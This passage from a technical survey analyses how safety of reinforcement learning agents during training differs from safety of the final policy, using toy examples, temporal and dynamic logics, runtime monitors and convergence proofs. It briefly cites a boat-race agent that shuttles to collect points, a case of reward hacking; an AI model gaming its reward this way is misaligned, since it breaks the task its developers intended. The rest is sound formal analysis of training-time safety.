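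On the fork, switching policies between episodes is safe because of the reset to s₀. Updating only between episodes resembles a dwell time, but waiting alone isn't enough. An agent that updates every two steps, always after the first action of an episode, waits just as long and can still crash.

The same issue affects *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), a recent proposal for learning without shields in which an agent chooses among a fixed set of certified controllers for a hovering quadcopter. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the quadcopter stays safe for any sequence of choices, including during exploration. Their problem statement correctly requires a single set of states that none of the controllers ever leaves. However, their proof gives each controller its own Lyapunov function (a measure of distance from the target that shrinks under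 that controller) and hence its own safe set. Each of the two rules above also has its own Lyapunov function, yet together they drive the state out of any bounded region. The proof therefore supports the safety of each controller on its own, but safety under arbitrary switching still requires a common set. All the policies that Tsai and colleagues evaluated in simulation did stay safe.

Updates in the middle of an episode are common in practice, and not only in tabular Q-learning. In language model training, an episode is typically one answer, the state is the text so far, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of one. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a training system that interrupts half-written answers, loads the new weights and continues, so several policies may contribute to one answer. Waiting for every answer to finish would leave processors idle, and according to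 *Olmo 3* (2025), updating immediately made generation up to four times faster. The *Olmo 3* system also keeps the intermediate results that the old weights computed for the text so far. The new weights use these results to generate the rest of the answer, which no frozen version would reproduce. *Li²SAO* (2026) uses similar updates and discards samples from policies that are too many versions old, but it does so to keep training stable.

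### Safe policy, unsafe exploration

In cliff walking, a policy that follows the edge of the cliff never falls, so it satisfies final-policy safety with δ = 0. Exploration changes the result. The standard grid is 12 squares wide, with ten squares of cliff between the start and the goal. The shortest route goes up one square, right along the edge, and down to the goal. An agent on this route makes 11 decisions next to the cliff, one on the start square and ten along the edge. With ε = 0.1, each carries a 2.5% risk of a fall. Ignoring detours after other random moves, the probability of at least one fall on the way is

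1 − 0.975¹¹ = 0.24

A fall returns the agent to the start, where it faces the same risks again, so it falls about 0.32 times per episode on average. That is about 160 falls in 500 episodes, from a policy that never falls when it is frozen and run without exploration.

The textbook comparison of Q-learning and Sarsa on this task measures performance during learning, where Sarsa scores higher because it keeps away from the edge. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods settle on the shortest route, so two algorithms with the same safe final policy can differ greatly in how often they fall while learning it. Even Sarsa can't remove the risk while ε stays at 0.1, because the start square borders the cliff and the first move alone carries a 2.5% risk of falling, whatever route the agent prefers.

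Mitta and colleagues point out that many standard methods assume the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. On the cliff, that includes stepping off the edge infinitely often. This usual condition for learning the best policy therefore rules out learning-run safety in any environment where some available action leads to an unsafe state.

Avoiding accidents during training can make the final policy less safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a safe final policy and a low number of violations during training as separate goals, and describes the second as competing directly with the first. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities may regard an action as risky merely because it has rarely tried it. If it never tries the action again, it may miss a faster or even safer route.

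Safety definitions differ in whether they account for exploration. *SafeAdapt* defines a policy as safe if its deterministic actions are safe in every state where some action would be unsafe. The edge-following policy meets this definition, but the definition does not guarantee safety when exploration adds random moves.

Vignola and colleagues avoid the gap by acting with the same policy they check, without adding random moves. For each episode, their algorithm looks for a policy that visits enough poorly understood states to be informative and meets the cost limit in every sampled model of the environment. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, this kept costs within the limit throughout training. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. The method must start with at least one policy that is safe under all the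 dynamics considered possible. They note that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose every policy in a learning run has a 1% chance of crashing in an episode, and the episodes are independent. With δ = 1%, the run satisfies both final-policy and every-policy safety. The probability of at least one crash in 100 episodes is

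1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

To keep the risk of the whole run at 1%, each of the 100 episodes can have a risk of only about 0.01%. The run's risk is at most the sum of its episodes' risks, whether or not the episodes are independent. If training has no fixed end, the limit on each episode's risk must shrink fast enough for the sum to stay small. For example, the limit could be 0.5% for the first episode, 0.25% for the second, and half the previous limit for each one after that.

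In the guarantee by Vignola and colleagues, the failure probability of 2δ does not accumulate in this way, because it covers the whole run, however many episodes it has. It mainly reflects the chance that the learned model's error bounds are wrong or that none of the sampled models is close to the real environment, and the same set of samples is used for all episodes. The cost limit d, however, applies to each episode separately. If a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0, and d = 0.01, each episode may have a 1% chance of a crash, so a run of 100 episodes can satisfy the theorem and still have a 63% chance of at least one crash. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint applies to expected total cost, and they name constraints on individual states as future work.

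### Safe run, unsafe policy

Conversely, training can pass without an accident and still produce a dangerous policy. A shield on the fork could replace b with a in l and a with b in r, so that even an agent that chooses at random reaches the goal in every episode. If the agent credits the result to the action it proposed, the two actions in l appear equally good, as do the two in r, and Q-learning gives it no basis for preferring either. After a thousand episodes without a crash, the agent may still choose at random, in which case it will crash in half of its episodes once the developer removes the shield.

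*RECREG* (2026) uses the same shielded policy in training and in deployment. Its safety proof holds for any task policy under the shield, so it guarantees safety only while the shield is in place.

Turchetta and colleagues assume that the teacher's interventions are unavailable after training, like the motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions in a laboratory, so they limit how often the student may need help. Let τ be the permitted average number of visits to trigger states per episode, and κ′ the permitted number of failures that the teacher doesn't prevent. Without the teacher, every visit to a trigger state could become a failure, so the student's failure rate is at most τ + κ′. With τ = 0.008 and κ′ = 0.002, it stays within 1%. Learning safety requires a different condition, that the student can't reach an unsafe state without first passing through a trigger state. A teacher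 can meet this condition while the student still relies on its help in every episode, and a student may become competent even though its teacher missed some early failures.

A policy can also look safe because the agent never met the dangerous states. No number of episodes from s₀ will reveal policy A's wrong choice in r, but the policy will fail immediately whenever deployment starts the agent in r. In a short run, the agent may also miss dangerous states by chance. If training stops immediately after the last update, the final policy π_K has never acted, so a training record without violations describes only the earlier policies.

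A run can be safe even when every policy used in it is unsafe. Shorten and colleagues mention that switching can sometimes stabilise systems that are unstable on their own, and something similar can happen in the fork. Let policy C play a in s₀ and b in l and r, and let policy D play b in s₀ and a in l and r. Each policy crashes in every episode if it is kept fixed, C through l and D through r. An agent that uses C for its first action and D for its second goes from s₀ through l to the goal every time.

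### When the properties coincide

Every-policy safety and learning-run safety amount to the same thing under five conditions:

- Updates happen only between episodes.
- Every episode starts from an initial state that the proof about the policy covers.
- The agent follows πₖ itself, with no added exploration.
- No shield, teacher or person overrides its actions.
- The tolerance δ is zero.

Under the first four conditions, each episode of the learning run follows one frozen policy. If none of these policies can crash, the run can't crash, however long it lasts. With a positive tolerance, the run's risk can grow to the sum of the episodes' risks, which is why the fifth condition matters.

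If a training run has zero probability of a crash, then the policies it used are safe, but only from the initial states that the resets can produce and only for the length of a training episode. This guarantee covers the final policy only if that policy also ran for at least one episode. Safety of the final policy never implies the other two properties, even under all five conditions, because a safe final policy can follow any number of unsafe ones.

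Real training often violates several of these conditions at once. Tabular Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration violates the first and the third. Resets are a problem for physical machines because someone has to return the robot to its starting position. Vignola and colleagues say that the manual resets their episodic setting requires are difficult to implement in practice. A reset also has to restore everything else that affects safety, including the condition of the tyres and the battery charge.

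## Whether temporal logics can express both time scales

Researchers usually state safety properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of "always" and "eventually", or in PCTL, which adds bounds on probabilities. Both logics describe change only over the time indexed by t.

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), which concerns agents whose tasks are written in temporal logic, gives this example:

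F(A ∧ X F(B ∧ X F C)) ∧ G ¬D

X means "at the next step", so the agent must reach A, later B and later still C, and must never enter the dangerous state D. The next step is always an environment step, so if an update replaced the policy between A and B, the formula would have the same truth value as on a run with the same states but no update.

A PCTL formula is true or false at a state of a Markov chain. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) gives the standard semantics, in which P≥0.99 [ G safe ] holds in s₀ if the runs that start there and stay safe have a total probability of at least 0.99. The formula takes every random branch into account, but all the branches belong to one chain and therefore to one policy. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) describes this as a general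 limitation of temporal logics, whose formulas apply to a fixed configuration of the system and so can't express whether it would stay safe after a switch to another controller. Neither LTL nor PCTL has a symbol for what holds after the next policy update.

### A formula with two kinds of "always"

Every-policy safety needs one statement inside another. The inner statement is about a frozen policy, whose runs must always stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The outer statement requires this at every learning step. With subscripts to show which counter each "always" refers to, the formula is

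Gₖ P≥1−δ [ Gₜ safe ]

A formula that covers both time scales can be interpreted over a sequence of Markov chains M₀, M₁, …, M_K, where each M_i is the chain induced by π_i, and π₀, π₁, …, π_K are the policies that training produces.

- P≥1−δ [ Gₜ safe ] is true at learning step k if the runs of Mₖ that start in s₀ and never become unsafe have a total probability of at least 1 − δ.
- Gₖ φ is true at learning step k if φ is true at steps k, k+1 and so on up to K.

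Training satisfies the whole formula if the formula is true at step 0. An ordinary PCTL model checker can evaluate the inner part, one chain at a time. The new operator, Gₖ, moves from one chain to the next.

On the fork, the gradual change from policy A to policy B gives a sequence of 101 chains. With δ = 1%, the inner formula is true in the first and last chains and false in the 99 between, so the nested formula is false. Replacing Gₖ with FₖGₖ ("eventually always") makes the formula true, because it then requires only that the policies be safe from some learning step onwards. For a finite sequence, this is equivalent to final-policy safety.

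The subscripts are essential because nesting one ordinary G inside another adds nothing in LTL, where "always always safe" means the same as "always safe". Learning theorists already use two indices for a similar reason. *From Ticks to Flows* (2026), a mathematical study of how neural agents change during training, writes the environment's state as s with two subscripts, one for environment time and one for the number of gradient updates. It describes the agent as having two "clocks".

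To allow for the randomness of training, the second probability bound from the previous section goes around the whole formula:

P≥1−η [ Gₖ P≥1−δ [ Gₜ safe ] ]

Here η is the permitted chance that training produces any policy over the limit. Combining the two bounds into a single average would lose information. Suppose one training procedure always ends with a policy that crashes in 1% of its episodes. In 98% of training runs, a second procedure ends with a policy that never crashes, and in the other 2% it ends with one that crashes in half of its episodes. Averaged over training runs, both procedures have a crash rate of 1%. But a developer who trains and deploys one policy has a 2% chance of getting a terrible one from the second procedure and no such chance with the first.

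### The case for a single timeline

A sceptic could reply that the second "always" is unnecessary, because a learning algorithm is itself one fixed rule. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write policies as programs, defines a policy broadly enough to include a learner. The policy has a memory h, and in each step it turns an observation o and the memory into an action and a new memory:

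(a, h′) = μ(o, h)

Let h hold the parameters θ and the stored data D, and let μ choose the action and carry out any update. This gives the larger system of the previous section, a single Markov chain over the triples (s, θ, D). We can check LTL and PCTL formulas on this chain without adding new symbols.

The sceptic is right about learning-run safety. The formula P≥1−δ [ G safe ], evaluated on the combined chain, expresses learning-run safety and automatically accounts for exploration and mid-episode updates. The formula is correctly false on the fork if B replaces A after the first action.

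Every-policy safety is different because it concerns what would happen if learning stopped, whereas learning continues in the actual training run. Two learners on the fork show that no LTL or PCTL formula about the states visited in that run can express it. The first learner keeps policy A forever. The second alternates between policies C and D within each episode, as in the previous section. Both learners go from s₀ through l to the goal every time, so any such formula is true of both or false of both. But only the first learner has every-policy safety, because A is safe when frozen, while C and D each crash every time when frozen.

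The sceptic can still rescue the single timeline by adding the missing runs to the model. In every state of the combined system, add a second possible move, "stop", which returns the environment to s₀ and switches learning and exploration off for good. PCTL can then express every-policy safety, provided the formula must hold for every choice of when to stop:

P≥1 [ G ( just stopped → P≥1−δ [ G safe ] ) ]

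The policy is not updated after a stop, so the inner operator covers exactly the runs of the frozen policy. Without the stop move, it would cover runs in which the agent keeps learning. The formula needs no second "always" over learning steps, but the model needs a learning mode and a frozen mode, and the frozen mode must contain a separate copy of the environment for every policy that training might produce.

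### What the combined model costs

Programs such as Storm build a list of states, and a learner's memory makes that list very long even when the environment is small. With exact arithmetic, the Q-learning estimate in the first section would never repeat a value, so a single table entry is enough to make the combined chain infinite.

Rounding makes the number of values finite, but it is still too large to manage. The bridge-repair policy that Gross verified has at least 786,432 weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the number of possible settings has more than seven million digits. Training reaches only a small fraction of these settings, determined partly by chance. If each update had just two possible outcomes, 100 updates could lead to about 10³⁰ different policies.

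The stored data add to the problem. An episode on the fork goes left or right and then ends at the goal or the crash, so there are four possible episodes. A memory of the last 100 episodes in order therefore has 4¹⁰⁰ possible contents, or about 10⁶⁰. A learning rule that ignores the order needs only the number of episodes of each kind, which leaves 176,851 possibilities. This reduction depends on knowing exactly what the learning rule uses.

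### Neglecting and collapsing the learning dimension

A verification method neglects the learning dimension if its model contains only one policy. Checking policy A on the fork is an example.

A method collapses the learning dimension if it allows the policy to change but doesn't track the learning steps separately. It can do this by merging both time scales into one, as the combined chain does before the stop move is added. With that chain, we can detect the crash that occurs when B replaces A mid-episode, but we can't distinguish the learner that keeps A from the learner that alternates between C and D.

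Another way to remove the dimension is to cover all policies at once. The verifier lets the agent take any available action in any state and computes the highest crash probability that any policy could have. If this probability is zero, all three safety properties follow, because no update or exploratory action can cause a crash. On the fork, however, the probability is 1, since some policies always crash. The method therefore proves nothing about a learner that would never leave policy A.

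Neglecting the learning steps or collapsing the two time scales into one is fine if the conclusion matches the model. A developer who freezes the policy loses nothing by neglecting the learning steps. But it is a mistake to use a proof that neglects them to support a claim about every policy in a training run.

### Logics with an operator for change

Dynamic logic, which dates from the 1970s, has the right structure. Its formulas include programs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic*, [α]A means that A is true after every execution of the program α. The program α;β runs α and then β, and α* repeats α any finite number of times.

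Tabular Q-learning fits into this language if four short programs describe its parts. Let "explore" be one environment step of training, including any random action and the return to s₀ after an episode. Let "learn" be one update, "reset" a return to s₀ at any moment, and "run" one step of the current policy without exploration or learning. The safety properties, with a tolerance of zero, become:

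| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Learning-run safety | [(explore; learn)*] safe |
| Every-policy safety | [(explore; learn)*] [reset; run*] safe |
| Final-policy safety after K updates | [(explore; learn)ᴷ] [reset; run*] safe |

Because run* may end after any number of steps, the formulas cover every state along the frozen run, not just the last. The learner that alternates between C and D satisfies the first formula and fails the second, so dynamic logic distinguishes it from the learner that keeps A. The logic also has a rule for proving statements about loops: if φ implies [α]φ, then φ implies [α*]φ. To prove every-policy safety, it would be enough to find a condition that holds at the start, that every round of exploring and learning preserves, and that implies the current policy is safe when frozen.

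Basic dynamic logic has no probabilities, however, so it can require that a crash be impossible but not that its probability be below 1%. The program names "explore" and "learn" also don't define how Q-learning works, so someone still has to specify how each program changes the state, which brings back the large combined model.

In other logics, the operator changes the model itself. In *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic for Epistemic Social Network Dynamics (Extended Version)* (2019), a formula [update]φ is true in a model if φ is true in the model that the update produces. If the models were induced Markov chains, [update]φ would mean "φ holds after the next update", so Mₖ would satisfy it whenever Mₖ₊₁ satisfied φ. Unlike in reinforcement learning, though, agents in this logic learn by finding out facts about their neighbours in a social network and ruling out possibilities that conflict with those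 facts.

Baltag, Li and Pedersen (2019), in *On the Right Path*, use separate operators for acting and for being corrected. Their logic describes a game on a graph in which a Learner tries to reach a goal by moving along links she believes are correct inferences. After each move, a Teacher may add a correct link that she has overlooked or delete a wrong one. If the deleted link is already part of her path, she has to go back to the point before it. Reaching the goal by a wrong link does not count as a win. One operator covers the Learner's moves and three cover the Teacher's corrections, so a formula can state what she will be able to do after a given correction. However, the game has no probabilities, and the Teacher chooses the corrections freely, whereas a reinforcement learning agent computes its updates from rewards.

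Two more logics describe updates to a neural network's weights. In *The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2022) introduced an operator for one Hebbian update, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. In *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024) replaced it with an operator for repeating the update until it has no further effect. They showed how to translate any formula with this operator into one without it, and checked the main proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. Because of this translation, if the axioms for the network without learning are complete, the axioms for learning are complete too.

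The earlier operator is more useful for safety during training, because the later one skips the intermediate networks and describes only the end result. Neither logic includes an environment or a reward, and the completeness result applies only to networks whose neurons are either on or off.

Leuştean and Macovei (2025), in *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training*, came closer to ordinary training by making gradient descent part of a logic. Its truth values range from 0 to 1, and its operators include "init", "train" and "stop". In their worked example, a network should output 0.8 but outputs 0.626. The error of 0.174 exceeds the permitted 0.1, so an axiom requires an update to the weights, and the next round of training begins. They also expressed a limit of E rounds by adding 1/E to a truth value in each round and stopping when it reaches 1. This is a formal property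 of the training process, not just of the finished network. But the training is supervised, with a correct answer for every input, so the logic does not need to represent an agent's states, actions or policies.

Kazemi and Paoletti started from the other side, with a logic for Markov decision processes, and added a way to ask "what if?". Their logic, PCFTL, extends PCTL's probability operator with an intervention I and a number of steps t:

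I@t . P≥p ( φ )

This means that φ would have a probability of at least p if, t steps ago, someone had made the change I. In their example, the change replaces a robot's navigation policy with another. With t = 0, the formula concerns the robot's chance of reaching its goal safely if it switched policies now. With t = 5, it concerns the robot's chance if it had switched five steps ago and met the same chance events as in the actual run.

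An intervention that switched off updates would nearly express "if learning stopped here". But PCFTL has no operator that produces the next policy, so the formula must specify the new policy in advance. An intervention at t = 0 also begins in the robot's current state, while every-policy safety restarts from an initial state. PCFTL covers only a limited number of steps, so it can't express safety over an unlimited run.

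The gap remains an open research topic. Monash University's *A Logic for Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an undated description of a student project, notes that logics over MDPs typically fail to express properties of learning behaviour. The project aims to define a logic that can express them for multi-agent systems, and to build a model checker for it.

### Obligations and policy changes

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, separates what an agent does from what it ought to do. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) applies it to agents that maximise reward. In the paper's logic, an agent is obliged to ensure φ if every optimal policy ensures φ. The obligations therefore depend on the environment and the rewards, and do not change as the agent's policy changes during training.

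To check an obligation, their program computes an optimal policy, removes all other actions from the model and gives the resulting chain to Storm. On a pole-balancing model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, the listed obligation checks took between 21 and 25 seconds. The optimal policy's chain had fewer than 200,000 transitions, which probably explains the speed. The check examines only this policy, so it leaves out the learning dimension.

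Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do study policy changes, but outside the logic. In one experiment, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high winds and must avoid a playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The policy with the highest reward almost always flies over the playground, so their algorithm adjusts it in small steps. Each step raises the probability of avoiding the playground if it is below 0.75 and improves the reward otherwise. The probability rises to the threshold and then oscillates around it, with an expected reward of almost 120, compared with 142 for the original policy. Many early policies therefore violate the requirement, as do some later ones. The nested formula would be false of this sequence of policies, but it can't be written in their logic, so they present the evidence as a graph.

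Another of their experiments produced an unsafe policy from a safe training run. In 24 randomly generated gridworlds, coins earned the agent a reward, but it had to avoid the squares containing them with a probability above 0.75. During training, a shield blocked every action that would violate this requirement, so the agent never took one. When the agent followed only the reward, however, its policy had on average less than a 0.2 probability of meeting the requirement without the shield.

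Makarova and Abbas tried to satisfy the constraint at every step. Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets a PCTL requirement, for example that the agent reaches a target with probability at least λ. It then goes through the states one at a time, changing an action if the new one earns more reward and passes a test. They state in their proof that every policy in the sequence satisfies the requirement. They make this claim of every-policy safety in ordinary mathematics because PCTL cannot express it.

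The proof has a gap. The algorithm tests whether the agent would reach the target with probability at least λ from the state where the action changes, but the requirement applies to the initial state. Let λ = 0.5, and suppose the agent gets from s₀ to a second state with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails. The current action in the second state always reaches the target, so the policy succeeds with probability 0.6. Another action there earns more reward but reaches the target with probability 0.6. This action passes the test because 0.6 is above 0.5, but the new policy succeeds from s₀ with probability only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is below the required 0.5.

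This does not mean that the algorithm fails often. In the paper's four-state example, the required probability is 0.4, and the first listed policy reaches the target with probability 0.44 and the last with probability 1. The algorithm could close the gap by checking the whole requirement from s₀ after each proposed change and rejecting any change that fails.

### Checking the learning process while it runs

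Runtime verification observes the one training run that takes place, so it doesn't require building the combined model. A monitor program runs alongside the system, records what happens, and checks the record against a formal property. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) argues that learning agents need this because a property that held at design time may no longer hold after the agent has learned from new data.

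Their monitors check three properties of the learning process. The first, quality of learning, is whether the agent has seen enough of its environment to estimate the value of its policy accurately. The second is the distance to the optimal policy, which they express as the value of the current policy divided by an estimate of the best possible value. The third is the time to learn, an estimate of how many more interactions the agent needs to evaluate a policy.

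They illustrate the first monitor with a fictional police department that sends a patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station in each of six hourly shifts. The hour and the location together give 18 states, and the reward, from 0 to 3, reflects the severity of any crime the patrol spots. The monitor estimates the environment's probabilities and rewards from the recorded transitions and uses them to calculate how uncertain the policy's estimated value is. The property requires that, in every state, the estimated bias be below 5% of the value and the standard deviation below 2%.

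At first the monitor returns "unverified", because it can't calculate the uncertainty until the agent has tried every action in every state. It then returns "violated" while the estimates are still poor, and "satisfied" once they meet both thresholds. In the simulation, both measures shrank towards zero as data accumulated. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho compared the estimates with the true values, which were not available to the monitor, and found that when the property was first satisfied, the actual error was smaller than the estimated bias.

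These properties concern the learning dimension, since their truth changes during training. But each verdict applies only to the present moment, and the monitor can't predict when the quality property will become true. It also needs access to the policy and enough memory to store all past transitions. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho deliberately leave safety to other work, and accurate value estimates don't guarantee it. The agent in the boat race, for example, could have predicted exactly how many points its shuttling would earn.

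The patrol system must also try all 54 state-action pairs at least once before the first verdict. A system with this requirement cannot be safe during learning if any action leads to an unsafe state, as in the cliff example.

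## Proofs about the policy that learning converges to

A temporal-logic formula can also define the agent's task. A developer can convert the formula into a reward, instead of designing a reward separately and checking the formula after training. If the conversion is correct, an agent that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. A proof that learning converges to an optimal policy then also shows that this policy is as likely as possible to satisfy the formula. Such proofs cover a changing policy, but only in the limit of endless training.

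### From a formula to a reward

Suppose a robot must return to a charging point again and again and must never crash. In LTL, the requirement is G F charge ∧ G ¬crash.

A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express every LTL task. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a trip from s to t and back, where the right reward for a move halfway depends on whether the agent has already reached t. The standard remedy is an automaton, a simple machine that reads a label for each state the agent visits and keeps track of the task. The robot's automaton needs three states:

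- q₀: the robot has not crashed and is away from the charging point.
- q₁: the robot has not crashed and is at the charging point.
- q₂: the robot has crashed. The automaton never leaves this state.

A run meets the requirement if and only if the automaton enters q₁ infinitely often.

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) uses such automata in a method called logically constrained reinforcement learning. After each environment step, the automaton reads the new state's label and moves. The agent then receives a reward r if the automaton is in an accepting state, such as q₁, and 0 otherwise. The agent learns values for pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state, so its policy can depend on what has happened so far. If a task has several places to revisit, the agent gets no further reward at one of them until it has visited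 the others.

The robot receives no penalty for a crash and loses only the rewards it could have earned later. To keep the total finite, each reward counts for η times as much as the one before, where η is slightly below 1. A run that meets the requirement therefore earns

r + ηr + η²r + … = r / (1 − η)

If η is too small, the learner can choose the wrong policy. Let r = 1 and η = 0.95, so a successful run earns 20. Under one policy, the robot has a 30% chance of charging forever and otherwise crashes before it charges, for an expected reward of 6. Under another, it always charges ten times and then crashes, which earns 8.0. The learner prefers the second policy, although it never meets the requirement. With η = 0.999, the expected rewards are 300 for the first policy and about 10 for the second, so the learner chooses the first.

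Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that if η is close enough to 1, a policy that maximizes expected reward also maximizes the probability of meeting the formula. How close η must be depends on the environment. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, object to similar conversions because the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner is meant to do without. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes the converted tasks as proxies that match the formula only in an unreachable limit.

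The highest probability also need not be high. If every possible policy crashes in half of its runs, the theorem still holds for a policy that crashes in half of its runs. In an earlier version of the paper, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) explain that they certify a policy by quantifying how safe it is, so a certified policy is not necessarily safe enough to use.

### The frozen lake

One experiment used a simulated frozen lake, a gridworld in which chance affects the agent's moves. The agent had to visit four regions in order and avoid unsafe ones. For lakes of three sizes, Hasanbeig and colleagues compared the learner's estimate of its success probability with the best possible value, which they computed with PRISM. They averaged the estimates over ten training runs and reported standard errors.

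| States | Episodes | Learner's estimate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2,000 | 0.846 ± 0.135 | 0.973 |
| 400 | 7,000 | 0.735 ± 0.235 | 0.972 |
| 1,600 | 5,000 | 0.947 ± 0.011 | 0.947 |

The learner's estimate was almost exactly right on the largest lake but well below the correct value on the other two after thousands of episodes. The estimates come from the learner's own value table, so a low one could mean a poor policy or a good policy whose value was underestimated.

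The results do not include how often the agent entered an unsafe region during training. The algorithm treats this as a normal event. When the automaton reaches a state from which success is impossible, the episode ends and the agent starts again. The software that Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2022) released for the method in *LCRL* explores with ε = 0.1 by default.

### What the theorem says about learning steps

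To find the policy with the highest reward, the method relies on the convergence theorem for Q-learning. In its usual form, the theorem has three conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify.

The estimates then approach the correct values with probability 1. The learning rate listed for the lake experiments is 0.9. If it stays at 0.9, the third condition fails and each estimate depends mostly on the latest outcome, which may explain some of the spread between runs.

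In the notation of the previous section, convergence means that for every margin, FₖGₖ ("the policy is within this margin of the best") holds over an infinite sequence of policies. The formula doesn't specify a learning step by which this must happen, so it can be true even if the first billion policies all crash. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, convergence is a liveness property, because it remains possible after any finite run. It therefore can't imply learning-run safety, which a single crash permanently violates.

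The second condition makes matters worse because, as the cliff example showed, an agent that tries every action infinitely often also tries the unsafe ones infinitely often. Reducing exploration over time does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent on the fork already knows the right actions in l and r, and explores in episode k with probability 1/k at each step. Half of its random actions are wrong, so it crashes with probability 1/(2k). The expected number of crashes is 3.7 in the first thousand episodes and 7.2 in the first million, and it grows without limit. If the agent explores with probability 1/k² instead, the expected total is only 0.8 crashes. But then the agent almost surely stops trying the wrong actions eventually, and the theorem no longer applies. Cautious RL, a later method, adds safety during learning.

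Resets hide how serious the conflict is, because they let the agent survive its mistakes. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that get no resets and can't rule out any computable environment in advance. They require the agent eventually to act as well as possible from its current situation, and they assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, they prove that every event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible. The agent is therefore either destroyed or permanently loses the ability to bring about its own destruction, which they call incapacitation.

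The proof starts with an agent that gives up on some sequence of actions after a finite number of tries. There is a possible environment that has looked the same so far, but where one more try would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every environment can't ignore this one, so it has to keep trying everything. If each try of a dangerous sequence has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving n tries is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. The theorem doesn't cover a learner that knows its environment is a small MDP with resets. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and, in the limit, performs at least as well as the mentor.

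### What finite training can guarantee

A guarantee that holds after finite training would be more useful than one that holds only in the limit. The standard form is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It requires the learned policy to be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that the developer can calculate in advance. That number may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

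Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that such a guarantee exists only for formulas whose truth is always decided within a fixed number of steps, which excludes "never crash". Their argument uses two environments with a starting state g, a good state h and a bad state q. In the first environment, action a₁ leads from g to h with probability p, and action a₂ leads from g to q with probability p. In the second, the two actions swap roles. In both environments, the agent otherwise stays in g.

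The requirement is never to reach q. Until the agent leaves g for the first time, the two environments look identical and it can only guess which action is safe. If it guesses wrong and repeats the wrong action forever, it reaches q with probability 1. The chance of seeing no exit in N tries is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the agent needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

tries. For δ = 5%, this is 22 tries if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number is large enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms and found that the samples they needed rose sharply as p fell.

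The example also matters for safety during learning. If the two environments are equally likely, the agent's first exit from g leads to q, the state it is learning to avoid, with probability 1/2, whatever it tries. The agent therefore runs this risk in finding out which action is safe.

Either a time limit or a known lower bound on the transition probabilities restores the guarantee. If the requirement is only to avoid q for 100 steps, a p of one in a million hardly matters, because even the wrong action reaches q in that time with a probability of 0.01%. With a lower bound, an agent that knew p was at least 0.001 could stop after about 2,300 tries.

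In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (May 2026), Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues used guesses in place of the second kind of information. Their algorithm maximises the probability of reaching a goal. On the fork, this is the same as minimising the probability of a crash, because every episode ends at the goal or in a crash. The algorithm works in stages, each producing a new policy. In stage k, it assumes that every non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and collects enough samples for the policy to be within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ.

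Early policies may be suboptimal, but with probability 1 the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. Only finitely many deterministic policies ignore the past, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the second best. Once 1/2ᵏ is smaller than this gap, any policy whose success probability is within 1/2ᵏ of the best must be optimal. The failure probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. This result is stronger than ordinary convergence, which allows every policy to fall slightly short of optimal.

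But the algorithm can't determine when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the gap and the smallest transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues give a general lower bound on the gap, which is 2⁻³⁰ for a problem the size of the fork. This bound gives stage 30, although the true gap on the fork is 1. In tests on nine standard benchmarks, the policies typically became optimal by the second stage. On a benchmark about philosophers sharing forks, however, the learner had a good policy long before it could show that the policy was good, because the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to close only around stage 16.

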